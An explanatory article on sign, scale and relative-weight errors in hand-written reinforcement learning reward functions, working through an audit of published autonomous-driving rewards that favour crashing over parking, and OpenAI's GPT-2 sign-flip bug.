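# Sign, Scale and Relative-Weight Errors in Hand-Written Reinforcement Learning Reward Functions

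## What are sign, scale and relative-weight errors in a reward function?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers use it to train robots, driving software, game players and language models. The rule that produces the reward is called the reward function. People usually write it by hand as a weighted sum, with one term for each thing that matters in the task and a weight multiplying each term.

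Sign, scale and relative-weight errors are mistakes in the numbers in that sum. With a sign error, a term rewards what the designer meant to punish. With a scale error, a term is far larger or smaller than the designer thinks, usually because of its unit. With a relative-weight error, the designer thinks A matters more than B and chooses weights that seem to reflect this, but B outweighs A once the rewards add up. The program still runs with any of these mistakes, and the agent learns to maximise the sum as written.

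### From a single reward to the return

An agent acts in discrete steps. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings (for a car, perhaps its position and speed), takes an action and receives a reward. It picks actions according to its policy, which maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. Many tasks divide into episodes, such as one drive or one game. An episode ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, such as the destination or a crash, and no reward follows after that. A trajectory is one complete run.

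The usual hand-written reward at step t is

rₜ = Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(t)

where fᵢ(t) is some measurement taken at that step, such as metres travelled, and wᵢ is its weight. The form is old and still current. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models, starts from a score for correctness, adds a term for grounding, and subtracts penalties for cost, redundancy and actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar mixture for models that reason: weighted scores for the answer, the process and the format, minus weighted costs for unsafe content and length. In a plain sum every term counts regardless of the others. A model that answers wrongly but cheaply still benefits from being cheap, a weakness that *What Broke & Why* points out in its own reward. Any shortfall in one term is open to compensation by another, and the weights set the price.

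The agent does not maximise the reward of any single step. It maximises the return, which is the sum of rewards over the whole trajectory:

G = Σₜ γᵗ rₜ

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step into the future. At γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. Most tasks involve chance, so one policy can produce many trajectories, and the best policy is the one with the highest average return.

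The return may not match what the designer cares about. The task metric is a separate measure of success, such as the share of trips completed without a collision. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on a deliberately faulty reward and then scored their behaviour with the intended reward. Outside such experiments, the designer often has no second reward function, only a task metric or a judgement of whether the behaviour looks right.

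### What a term is worth once the rewards add up

This invented example uses a reward for a car that covers a 500-metre route at about 10 metres per second. At ten steps per second, the drive takes 500 steps, and γ is 1.

| Term | Measurement | Weight | When it applies | Contribution to the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | metres covered in the step (1 on average) | +1 | every step | +500 |
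| Discomfort | size of the acceleration in m/s² (0.4 on average) | −0.5 | every step | −100 |
| Collision | 1 at a crash, otherwise 0 | −100 | once at most | −100 if the car crashes |

A crash lowers the return by exactly as much as the ordinary discomfort of one complete drive, even though the collision weight is 200 times the discomfort weight.

The reason is visible if one changes the order of addition. Instead of adding up the terms within each step and then the steps, add up each term over the whole trajectory:

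G = Σᵢ wᵢ Fᵢ, where Fᵢ = Σₜ γᵗ fᵢ(t)

A term's effective weight is its contribution to the return, wᵢFᵢ, where wᵢ is the written weight and Fᵢ is the accumulated measurement. Besides wᵢ, it depends on the measurement's unit, since the same distance is 500 in metres but 0.5 in kilometres, and on how often the term applies. Doubling the route to a kilometre, with the same style of driving, doubles both progress and discomfort but leaves the crash penalty at 100.

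How often a bonus is given also seems to matter in a published experiment on simulated arm movement. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) compared reward weights for simulated users in several tasks. In the target-tracking task, the agent could collect the bonus many times in one trial instead of once, and smaller bonus weights worked better. The paper hypothesizes that this is because the repeated bonus adds up to a larger sum. Repeating a bonus does increase its total, but the study did not isolate the cause of the result.

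A term's effective weight, however, depends on the trajectory, so it changes with the behaviour being compared. Which of two policies scores higher depends on the difference in each term's contribution. If two cars both finish the route, each receives 500 for progress, so only the discomfort and collision terms can make their totals differ. If either car is compared with a parked one, which earns no progress reward, the progress term differs by the full 500.

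### The three errors

**Sign.** Suppose the designer of the driving reward stores discomfort as a positive quantity, then adds it instead of subtracting it. A smooth drive now returns 600 instead of 400, and a jerky drive with five times the acceleration returns 1,000 instead of 0. This mistake is easy to make because designers can record a penalty either as a positive cost to subtract, as in both of the language-model rewards above, or as a negative number to add. Fields also differ, since motion planning and control theory minimise cost, whereas reinforcement learning maximises reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues note in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023), an audit of published driving rewards, that multiplying a per-step cost by −1 turns it into a reward. Either convention works, but mixing them or applying the −1 twice produces a sign error.

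**Scale.** Suppose the signs are right, but the simulator reports distance in kilometres while the designer assumes metres. The weight is still the intended +1, but the distance it multiplies is a thousand times too small, so progress over the whole route contributes 0.5 instead of 500. The drive returns −99.5, less than the 0 of a car that never leaves its parking space.

A **relative-weight** error can occur even when every sign and unit is as in the table. Suppose the designer believes that avoiding a crash matters more than making progress, and so weights collision at 100 and progress at 1. A car that drives well for half the route and then crashes collects 250 for progress, loses 50 for discomfort and 100 for the collision, and ends with +100, while a parked car gets 0. The collision term is much larger than the progress term in any single step, as the designer intended, but the progress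 accumulated over the trajectory outweighs it. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives a smaller example, in which four steps of progress at +1 each and a crash at −1 total +3, against 0 for a car that stays idle. In the preprint of their audit, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) could test nine published driving rewards for this error, and seven gave a higher return to crashing than to staying idle.

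Scale and relative-weight errors both leave the reward terms in the wrong proportion, and it may be impossible to tell them apart from the trained agent's behaviour alone. A designer makes a scale error by misunderstanding what a number means, and a relative-weight error by understanding every number but misjudging how they will add up.

Pan and colleagues use the term "misweighting" for a reward that covers the same concerns as the intended one but gives them different relative importance. In their example, a traffic controller should reduce commute time and, to limit carbon emissions, acceleration. If the weight on acceleration is too small, the reward underpenalises emissions. They distinguish misweighting from measuring the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of commute time, and from measuring the right quantity over too small an area.

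A wrong weight does not always produce wrong behaviour. In the driving example, crashing halfway has a higher return than staying parked for every collision penalty below 200, and a lower one for every penalty above it. A designer who typed 250 instead of 2,500 would be off by a factor of ten, but the reward would still rank these two drives correctly. Pan and colleagues built four misweighted rewards, and their summary lists a fall in the intended reward for only one, which penalised lane changes too lightly. Another, for the Atari game Riverraid, gave too little weight to smooth movement, and the intended reward rose at first and then fell as training went on. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* found that distance weights spanning three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference to performance when the reward had no effort term, but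 that too large an effort weight made the agent fail the task. A wide range of weights can therefore be harmless, but a designer can't tell from the weights alone where that range ends.

### Only the ratios carry meaning

Multiplying the entire reward function by a positive constant c multiplies every trajectory's return by c, so whichever policy had the highest average return still has it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, treat this as already known from utility theory, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes positive scaling among the changes that preserve the set of optimal policies. The weights (1, −0.5, −100) and (0.01, −0.005, −1) therefore describe the same driving task. However, a given learning algorithm may still find the best policy more easily at one scale than at another.

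A weight is therefore large or small only in relation to the rest of the reward. A collision penalty of 100 is severe if the progress term totals 5 over a drive, but slight if it totals 5,000. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) treats the n weights as a vector and notes that only its direction matters, so a designer with n terms has n − 1 quantities to decide, which for the driving reward means two ratios. *SUN* (2026) applies the same principle in a system where a language model sets the weights of a robot's reward. The system divides the reward by the sum of the weights, and the model's instructions are to tune relative ratios.

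Multiplying only one term by ten changes the ratios between terms and therefore the task. Multiplying every term by a negative constant reverses the ranking of all policies, so the worst becomes the best. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can also change the ranking unless, as Knox states, all possible trajectories from a given state have the same length.

Missing terms and distortions from reward shaping are separate problems from sign, scale and relative-weight errors. A missing term leaves an outcome that matters out of the reward function, and adjusting the existing weights may not fix this. Reward shaping adds reward for behaviour thought to help, in order to speed up learning. A shaping term can distort the task even when its sign and size are what the designer intended.

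### Why people set the weights by hand

The right ratios between reward terms are hard to calculate because the measurements have no common unit. Shi and Knox list plausible measurements for a car journey: duration in seconds, cost in dollars, peak acceleration in m/s² as a stand-in for collisions, and a satisfaction score for the passengers' comfort. Adding these up requires exchange rates, such as how many seconds of delay are worth one dollar, and there is no published table of them. Even a single attribute can involve several units. Knox and colleagues tried to define a term for obeying the law and found that the penalties for breaking it come as fines, as time lost with police and courts, and perhaps as time in prison. They suspect that researchers so often set weights by trial and error partly because there is no principled way to weigh different units. In practice, this means training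 an agent, watching what it does and changing the reward.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. Governments already price some of the relevant outcomes. For example, the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life, the figure used to price small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million in 2020. However, Knox and colleagues knew of no driving agent trained on such a reward, and the method replaces the difficulty of choosing weights with the difficulty of pricing each outcome.

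A weighted sum may also be the wrong form for the reward. If success means reaching the destination without a collision, both conditions have to hold, but in a weighted sum of the two, enough progress can outweigh a crash. Shi and Knox still keep the linear form. It is easy to interpret and compute with, and a designer can put the non-linear part into the measurements, for instance by defining one that equals 1 only when the car arrives undamaged. Conflict between terms is not a sign of error. A fuel term may discourage the burst of acceleration that would avoid an accident, but Knox and colleagues observe that, at the correct weight, it would have a negligible effect on how often the car crashes, because avoiding a collision is worth so much more than saving fuel.

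Scale remains a problem when a language model writes the reward function. In *Text2Touch* (2025), a language model writes the reward functions for a robot hand that manipulates objects by touch. The prompt includes an instruction to check each reward component and rescale any that are significantly larger than the others to a proper range, but the model has to work out what range is proper.

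## What did an audit of published driving rewards find?

Knox and colleagues, from Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI, looked for errors of this kind in rewards that other researchers had published. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. These included all 13 papers they had found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues when the survey began, and six from respected venues that specialise in driving.

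They chose ten of the 19 papers, arbitrarily by their own account, and set out to reconstruct each reward function completely. Only one of the ten thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, time step length and the conditions that end an episode. The group got the missing details for the other nine by writing to their authors.

### A crash halfway against a parked car

The test compares the returns of two trajectories, one in which a car drives faultlessly halfway along its route and then crashes, and one in which it stays parked. Knox and colleagues assume that any stakeholder would prefer the parked car, so a reward function that gives the crash a higher return ranks them in the wrong order. The test needs no simulator or training, because the reward terms, route length and time limit are enough to calculate both returns.

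Knox and colleagues had to make some assumptions. They set the discount factor γ to 1, although eight of the nine rewards they could test came from agents trained with a lower value. They assumed that the car collected the best plausible reward before the crash, with no avoidable penalties. Where a paper gave too little information to estimate the length of the route, they assumed one kilometre. They could not test the reward in the tenth paper, by Huegle and colleagues, because a collision appears to be impossible in its task.

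Five of the nine rewards come from work in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. Dosovitskiy and colleagues released the simulator in 2017 with a reward of their own. In 2018, Liang and colleagues introduced CIRL, which uses reinforcement learning to refine a driver trained by imitation. *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, 2019) trains a car to get through a busy roundabout. *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) bases its reward on a desired speed, position and heading. In *Learning hierarchical behavior and motion planning for autonomous driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the agent chooses manoeuvres, such as a lane change, and a conventional motion planner carries them out.

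The other four cover more varied driving tasks. LeTS-Drive (Cai and colleagues, 2019) is about driving through crowds. Isele and colleagues (2018) studied crossing intersections with an obstructed view, Min and colleagues (2019) studied highway driving, and Jaritz and colleagues (2018) studied driving in a car-racing video game.

The roundabout reward is a convenient one to work through. At every step of a tenth of a second, the car earns its speed in metres per second, as long as that is no more than 5, and pays 0.1. A collision costs 10 and leaving the lane costs 1. Knox and colleagues assumed a 125-metre route at 5 metres per second, which puts the crash after 125 steps:

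125 × 5 − 125 × 0.1 − 1 − 10 = 601.5

A parked car gets no speed reward and loses 0.1 at each of the 500 steps before time runs out, so its return is −50. The drive that crashes returns 651.5 more than that, even after the collision penalty, which Chen and colleagues set at 10. Without the penalty, that drive would return 611.5, so the penalty has to exceed 661.5 for parking to have the higher return.

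The table gives the audit's returns for all nine rewards, with one misprint corrected. The last column, calculated as above, gives the collision penalty beyond which parking has the higher return if nothing else changes.

| Reward | Assumed route | Return, crash halfway | Return, parked | Collision penalty as written | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeTS-Drive | 40 m | −2,342 | −120 | about 2,326 at the assumed speed | 104 |
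| Isele and colleagues | 20 m | −10.1 | −1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | 125 m | 601.5 | −50 | 10 | 661.5 |
| CARLA | 1 km | 501 | 0 | 0.00002 at full damage | 501 |
| CIRL | 1 km | 16,900 | 0 | 100 | 17,000 |
| Min and colleagues | 1 km | 673.9 | 0 | 10 | 683.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 km | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 50 | 3,936 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 1 km | 599 | 25 | 1 | 575 |
| Jaritz and colleagues (racing game) | 9.87 km | 532,980 | 0 | none | 532,980 |

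Parking scores higher than crashing under only two of the rewards, LeTS-Drive and the intersection reward of Isele and colleagues. Under the other seven, crashing scores higher, and ranking parking above it would take a much larger crash penalty. The roundabout reward needs the smallest increase, a factor of 66. CIRL needs a factor of 170, and the reward of Toromanoff and colleagues needs a factor of 575.

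The racing game is a separate case because its reward has no collision term, and Knox and colleagues say it shouldn't be judged by real-world safety standards. Excluding it, six of eight rewards fail. Knox and colleagues did not calculate returns for the nine papers outside their chosen ten. From reading those rewards, they had the impression that a similar proportion would fail, but this is weaker evidence than the table.

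### How much risk the two other rewards allow

Ranking a parked car above one that is certain to crash is an easy test for a reward function. Usually the choice is between staying parked and starting a drive that will probably go well but might end in a crash. Knox and colleagues therefore added a third trajectory, a drive that reaches its destination, and calculated how likely success has to be before driving has a higher expected return than parking.

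The idea comes from utility theory. Suppose that a crash is worse than staying parked, and that staying parked is worse than arriving. Then there is some probability p of arriving at which a rational agent has no preference between parking and taking the chance. This is the indifference point. In terms of returns,

G(parked) = p · G(arrives) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

and solving for p gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrives) − G(crash)]

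The intersection reward has only three terms: −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed a crossing of 20 metres that takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps. A completed crossing therefore returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and a crash halfway returns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. A car that waits out the 20-second limit pays for 100 steps and gets −1. So

p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 9.1 / 10.9 = 0.835

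Under this reward, driving scores higher than parking for any car that gets across in more than 83.5% of its attempts, so a car that crashes in about one attempt in six breaks even.

To compare this with human driving, Knox and colleagues turned the probability into a distance. At the indifference point there are p / (1 − p) successful crossings for every crash, here 5.06. Each covers the whole route, and the crash adds half a route:

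(5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 km = 0.11 km per collision

LeTS-Drive has the strictest indifference point of the nine, p = 0.9617, or one crash in about 26 runs (1.02 km per collision). Its penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed at impact in metres per second, so it is already large at little more than walking pace. The seven rewards that rank a crash above parking have no indifference point between 0 and 1, so under them driving beats parking however often the car crashes.

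For human comparison, Knox and colleagues used police-reported collision rates for US drivers aged 16–17, who have the fewest kilometres per collision, and 50–60, who have the most. They estimated the rate for a drunk 16–17-year-old by applying a 37-fold increase in risk. Society allows sober 16-year-olds to drive but forbids drunk driving, so the collision rate it tolerates should lie between the sober and drunk teenagers' rates. None of the nine rewards sets a stricter standard than the drunk teenager's rate. Even LeTS-Drive's reward would rank driving above parking for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager, whose estimated rate is roughly one collision per 2,000 km.

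How large would the intersection penalty have to be to match even that? If C is the collision penalty and n is the number of successful crossings per crash at the indifference point, the returns above give

n = (C − 0.9) / 1.8

With C = 10 this is the 5.06 already found. With C = 0.9, the threshold in the table, it is zero, so the crash-versus-parked test is the special case in which the car never succeeds. One collision in 2,000 km is one in about 100,000 crossings of 20 metres, which requires a penalty of about 180,000. A reward can therefore pass the crash-versus-parked test by a factor of 11, as this one does, and still be too lenient by a factor of 18,000.

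The comparison with human drivers is rough, and probably harsh on these two rewards. Police reports leave out many minor collisions, whereas a simulator can count every contact. The human figures also average over all roads, while intersections and crowds are among the most dangerous parts of a drive. But these differences would have to explain a factor of 2,000 even in the better case, and one crash in 26 runs is a poor standard for driving among pedestrians regardless of how humans perform.

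### Checking the audit

Three of the printed returns do not match the terms listed beside them. For LeTS-Drive, both the preprint by Knox and colleagues and the journal version give the crash a return of −515.71. That return would make p 0.817, with only 0.20 km per collision, but the p printed a few lines below is 0.9617. The sum equals −515.71 if the v² in the penalty is omitted. Including v², at the assumed speed of 1.35 metres per second, gives a return of about −2,342 and a p of 0.9617, so the published conclusion is based on the correct number.

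The other two are from Min and colleagues, and the differences are small. Both versions give 673.9 for the crash and 1,357.9 for the completed drive, but at the listed 30 steps per second, the terms sum to 667.1 and 1,354.25. Rounding a step to 0.033 seconds explains the 673.9 but not the 1,357.9. At exactly 30 steps per second, the penalty needed in the table would be 677.1 instead of 683.9, and the crash would still score far higher than the parked car.

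The assumptions matter more than the misprints. Knox and colleagues encourage readers to try different assumptions and expect the qualitative results to hold. The length of the route was often a guess, but changing it leaves six of the seven failures in place. Under the audit's other assumptions, a car that crashes earns a higher return than one that never sets out once it has travelled about 7 metres in the highway task of Min and colleagues, 22 metres for Toromanoff and colleagues, and 31 metres for CIRL. In the CARLA reward, two metres of progress offset the penalty for leaving the lane. At the roundabout, a car that crashes at once loses about 11, compared with 50 for a parked car. In the racing game, any movement scores better than standing still.

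The penalties in the last column of the table are much less stable. They grow with the distance covered before the crash, so a route twice as long needs a penalty nearly twice as large. They show how far each reward was from the right order on one particular route, so they aren't values to copy.

For two of the rewards, no increase in the existing penalty would rank the parked car above the crash. Toromanoff and colleagues give −1 for every event that ends an episode, including standing still for no reason. Raising this shared penalty lowers both returns equally, so the crash stays ahead. The threshold of 575 applies only to a separate collision penalty. Strictly, it should be 576, because the audit leaves the −1 out of the parked car's return, which should be 24. Wang and colleagues' reward has the same problem, because its −50 covers both collisions and running out of time.

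Some of the parked cars are also rather artificial. In the highway task of Min and colleagues, the minimum speed is 40 km/h, so the agent cannot stop. Knox and colleagues scored the alternative of never sending the car out as 0. Someone deciding whether to use the car could reasonably consider that alternative, but the agent never faces the choice. The paper's first author also could not say how long a time step lasts in simulated time. This doesn't matter much, because Knox and colleagues assumed 0.033 seconds and the crash would still score higher unless a step lasted nearly 3 seconds. The two passes also depend on time limits. LeTS-Drive passes because Knox and colleagues ended the run at 120 seconds, whereas a car that accumulated its per-step penalty for 39 minutes would score worse than the one that crashed. If Isele's car waits for 60 seconds, the limit for intersections with an obstructed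 view, instead of 20, its p falls from 0.835 to 0.65.

Only the verdict on Wang and colleagues does not hold up. Their reward for a non-terminal step has terms for keeping close to a desired speed, distance travelled and distance from obstacles. Knox and colleagues held the desired speed at 60 km/h (16.67 metres per second) even for the parked car. The parked car therefore loses 16.67 at each of the 360 one-second steps before time runs out, about 6,001 in all, which is why its return is so low.

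But Wang and colleagues calculate the desired speed from the car's current speed. The agent can raise or lower it by a percentage, and the other manoeuvres leave it where it is. Any percentage of zero is zero, so a stationary car has a desired speed of zero and loses nothing on this term. The return for parking becomes

−360 (no distance travelled) + 2,700 (distance from obstacles) − 50 (out of time) = +2,290

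This return of 2,290 is far above the 174.8 for the crash, so the order reverses. Any desired speed below about 5.9 metres per second (21 km/h) reverses it. However, 2,290 is also far above the 549.6 for a completed drive. On this reading, the reward passes the crash-versus-parked test but has a different fault, because the car does best by never leaving.

The cause is a term that adds 7.5 per second to the reward of any car with no other vehicle within 20 metres, whether or not the car is moving. Knox and colleagues classify this term as reward shaping, which they found in 13 of the 19 papers.

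Even this correction depends on the sign of one term. Wang and colleagues print the distance from obstacles as part of a cost that the planner minimises, which would reward getting close to them. Knox and colleagues list it as a reward for keeping away, which is surely the intention. If the printed sign is taken literally and the desired speed is zero, parking returns −3,110 and the crash about −275, so the crash again scores higher. The fairest count is probably that six of the nine rewards clearly fail, or five of eight without the racing game, and that a seventh may fail depending on how one reads its paper.

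This arithmetic does not show what a trained agent will do. Knox and colleagues did not train any agents, and by their figures a completed drive has the highest return under all nine rewards, so an agent that can avoid a crash has an incentive to do so. Wang and colleagues' car usually reached its goal instead of parking or crashing. It succeeded in every benchmark test without traffic, and in 95% of tests with traffic in one town and 88% in another.

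The ranking matters for a car that cannot yet drive well. Chen and colleagues' best agent reached its goal in 58% of tests in dense traffic, and almost all its failures were collisions with the car in front. Chen and colleagues blame the agent's input, which did not directly state the speed of other vehicles. They may well be right, so the crashes are not evidence that the reward was at fault. Still, if each failure counts as a crash halfway to the goal, the reward favors this agent's driving over parking, and the collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 2,400 to reverse that.

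### Would a heavier penalty stop the car from driving?

Knox and colleagues discuss a practical reason to keep collision penalties low. An agent crashes constantly early in training. If the penalty for crashing is very large, the agent may correctly learn that its driving is not good enough and settle on standing still. It then gets no practice and never improves. The designers in the audit evidently anticipated stationary cars, since Chen and colleagues subtract 0.1 per step to discourage stopping, and Toromanoff and colleagues end the episode when the car stops.

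Under the intersection reward, an agent early in training can earn more by parking than by driving. Suppose that it crashes in nine attempts out of ten. With a crash penalty of 10, its average return from driving is 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 10.1, or about −9, against −1 for parking. Parking is the better policy until the agent succeeds 83.5% of the time. If the penalty were 180,000, parking would be better until the agent crashed no more than once in 100,000 crossings, and no agent starts with a crash rate close to that.

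Knox and colleagues reply that this argument is about training, whereas the reward function is supposed to describe the task. Whether a given penalty discourages crashes without discouraging driving depends on how well the agent drives at the time. A penalty that suits a beginner is too small for the same agent later on, so no fixed value works throughout training. They suggest setting the true reward according to the level of risk that would be acceptable on real roads, and treating leniency as temporary reward shaping. The collision weight would start small and rise to its true value as the agent improved, after which the agent would learn from the true reward alone. They also suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well.

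An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives the second suggestion some support. They first trained their agent to imitate human decisions in a simpler simulator, then continued with reinforcement learning in CARLA. This agent collected more reward than one that started from random behaviour, which mostly followed the route and did not change lanes. But the collision penalty was only 50, so the experiment does not show that a good start is enough when the penalty is in the thousands. Knox and colleagues leave that demonstration to future work.

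A rising penalty would not fully remove the difficulty either. If the agent still crashes too often when the weight reaches its true value, its best policy is to stop driving. That is arguably the correct outcome for a car that will carry passengers, since it isn't ready. But a researcher who needs the agent to keep practising has to raise the weight no faster than the agent's skill improves, and Knox and colleagues give no rule for the pace.

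### A later review of driving rewards

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner reviewed the driving literature again in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and sorted the reward terms by purpose into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. They did not calculate returns, so their review neither confirms nor contradicts the count of seven in nine. Five of the nine rewards appear in both studies.

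Their main criticism of how designers combine the terms is that most papers just add them. They cite 13 papers that do this and nine that put hand-tuned weights in front, and they describe the plain sum as giving safety the same weight as progress. This is misleading, because a designer can put the weight inside the term. CIRL is a plain sum, yet its penalty for hitting a vehicle is 100. Both rewards that pass the crash-versus-parked test, LeTS-Drive and the one by Isele and colleagues, are plain sums, but so are two that fail it, CIRL and the roundabout reward. The CARLA reward has explicit weights and also fails. Whether a paper writes out its weights is therefore weak evidence of whether they are right.

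Abouelazm and colleagues found only one method for validating a driving reward, the manual checks by Knox and colleagues, which include the two tests described here. Abouelazm and colleagues consider the checks hard to apply, for example when a designer must find out by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. This objection is fair for an open-ended search for loopholes, but weaker for comparing a crash with a parked car, because the designer already knows which two trajectories to compare, as well as the time limit, the step length and the rules for ending an episode.

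## What happens when a term has the wrong sign?

A term with the wrong sign rewards what the designer meant to punish, or the reverse. The collision term has the right sign in all eight of the audited driving rewards that have one. The only doubtful sign is on the obstacle-distance term in Wang and colleagues' reward.

### How a minus sign gets lost

Sign errors can come from a difference in convention, since control theory minimises cost while reinforcement learning maximises reward. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) relates the two in one line:

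J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ cₜ] = −E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ] = −V(π)

Here cₜ is the cost at step t and rₜ = −cₜ is the reward. J is the average total cost of the policy π, V is its average return, and E is the average over random outcomes. Control engineers usually make the cost positive everywhere except at the target, where it is zero. The reward is therefore negative or zero, and the best possible return is 0.

Authors in both fields know this causes confusion. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists equivalent terms for readers who know only one field's vocabulary, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) has a similar table. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) proves that the two formulations have the same optimal policies whenever the total is linear in the per-step costs, which is true of plain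 sums, discounted sums and long-run averages.

A pure cost therefore needs only one minus sign, but hand-written rewards are usually mixtures. The designer of a driving reward wants more progress and less discomfort, so the signs have to be settled term by term, and there are several places to put them. In Gymnasium, a library of standard reinforcement learning tasks, the Farama Foundation gives the reward for a four-legged robot called Ant as

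reward = healthy_reward + forward_reward − ctrl_cost − contact_cost

Both costs are positive numbers, and the formula subtracts them. Isaac Lab, a framework for training simulated robots, adds all its terms and puts the minus sign for a cost in its weight. Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* reproduces the settings for a humanoid robot, in which termination_penalty has a weight of −200.

A term can end up with the wrong sign when someone copies a weight between a system that adds its terms and one that subtracts its costs. For a small four-legged robot, the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends a control-cost weight of 0.05 to penalise large actions. In a framework that adds its terms, a weight of +0.05 on the same measurement would reward large actions. In a formula that subtracts its costs, the −200 would give the humanoid a reward of 200 for falling over.

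A term's name may not make its sign clear either. In a Gymnasium task where a cart balances two linked poles, the reward is a bonus for staying upright minus a distance penalty and a velocity penalty. The Farama Foundation's *Inverted Double Pendulum* describes the velocity penalty as a negative reward, but subtracting it discourages speed only if it is a positive number. A programmer who followed the description, stored a negative number and then subtracted it would reward speed. The printed formula for this penalty also uses the angular velocities rather than their squares. Taken literally, it would reward a joint for turning faster in the negative direction, though this is presumably a documentation error.

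Refactoring, or reorganising code without intending to change its behaviour, can introduce the same error into a correct reward. Suppose a function returns a discomfort of 3 and the calling code subtracts it. A colleague who thinks penalties should be negative changes the function to return −3 but overlooks the subtraction. The agent now gains 3 instead of losing 3, and neither piece of code looks wrong on its own.

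### OpenAI's flipped reward

The best-known sign error in reinforcement learning came from a refactoring. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe how they trained OpenAI's language model GPT-2 on several writing tasks. In one of them, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a positive and happy tone. Human labellers chose the best of four continuations, and a second network, the reward model, learned from their choices to give any continuation a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusted GPT-2 to increase

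R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where x is the passage, y is the continuation and r is the score from the reward model. ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model would write y after x, and π(y|x) is the same probability for the model in training. The subtracted part is the KL penalty. Its name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of this logarithm over the texts that the trained model writes. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they move apart, and β is its weight.

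The labellers judged only the tone, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In a trial with an automatic sentiment score and no penalty, the model wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The score in this reward is learned, but people wrote the formula that combines it with the penalty, including both signs.

When Ziegler and colleagues were fine-tuning GPT-2, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model learned to write continuations that had negative sentiment but were still natural language. Ziegler and colleagues call the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the passage it was continuing was innocuous.

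Their account is only a paragraph long, and on a first reading the algebra seems to come out wrong. Changing both signs in r − β·KL gives −r + β·KL, which rewards the model for moving away from natural language. The description makes sense if "the reward" means the whole of R. The penalty then changes sign once inside the formula and again when the whole formula does:

−(r + β·KL) = −r − β·KL

In *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the script of an explanatory video, the forum user Writer suggests that deleting one minus sign would have been enough to cause the bug if the code used the affected variable in both places. Writer calls this explanation plausible but unconfirmed, because OpenAI never published the exact details. But the output is hard to explain otherwise, as the four possible combinations show.

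| Score | KL term | Text with the highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| +r | −β·KL | happy and fluent, as intended |
| −r | −β·KL | offensive and fluent, as in the bug |
| +r | +β·KL | gibberish, with some preference for happy words |
| −r | +β·KL | gibberish, with some preference for offensive words |

A rough calculation shows why a KL term with the wrong sign leads to gibberish whatever the sign of the score. Ziegler and colleagues scaled the score to a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's continuations. Each continuation is 24 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Suppose the trained model always writes one particular string, and the original model would give each of its tokens a probability of 1 in 50,257. The logarithm in the formula is then 24 × ln 50,257, or about 260. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*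 (2023), a reproduction of OpenAI's code, starts β at 0.15 for this task. The flipped KL term would therefore add about 39 to the reward for the nonsense string, far more than any change of tone is likely to add through the score.

Tuning β automatically would have made this worse. Ziegler and colleagues raised β whenever the divergence exceeded a target. Raising β pulls the model back if the term is a penalty, but pushes it further away if the term is a bonus.

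In the actual bug, the KL penalty still worked and kept the offensive text readable. Ziegler and colleagues' formula for the optimal policy shows this effect. With the correct signs, the policy is proportional to ρ(y|x)·exp(r/β), which is the original model's text reweighted towards high scores. Negating r gives ρ(y|x)·exp(−r/β), which reweights the same fluent text towards low scores. More careful labelling would not have helped, because with r negated, a reward model that is better at recognising what people reject is also better at training the policy to produce it.

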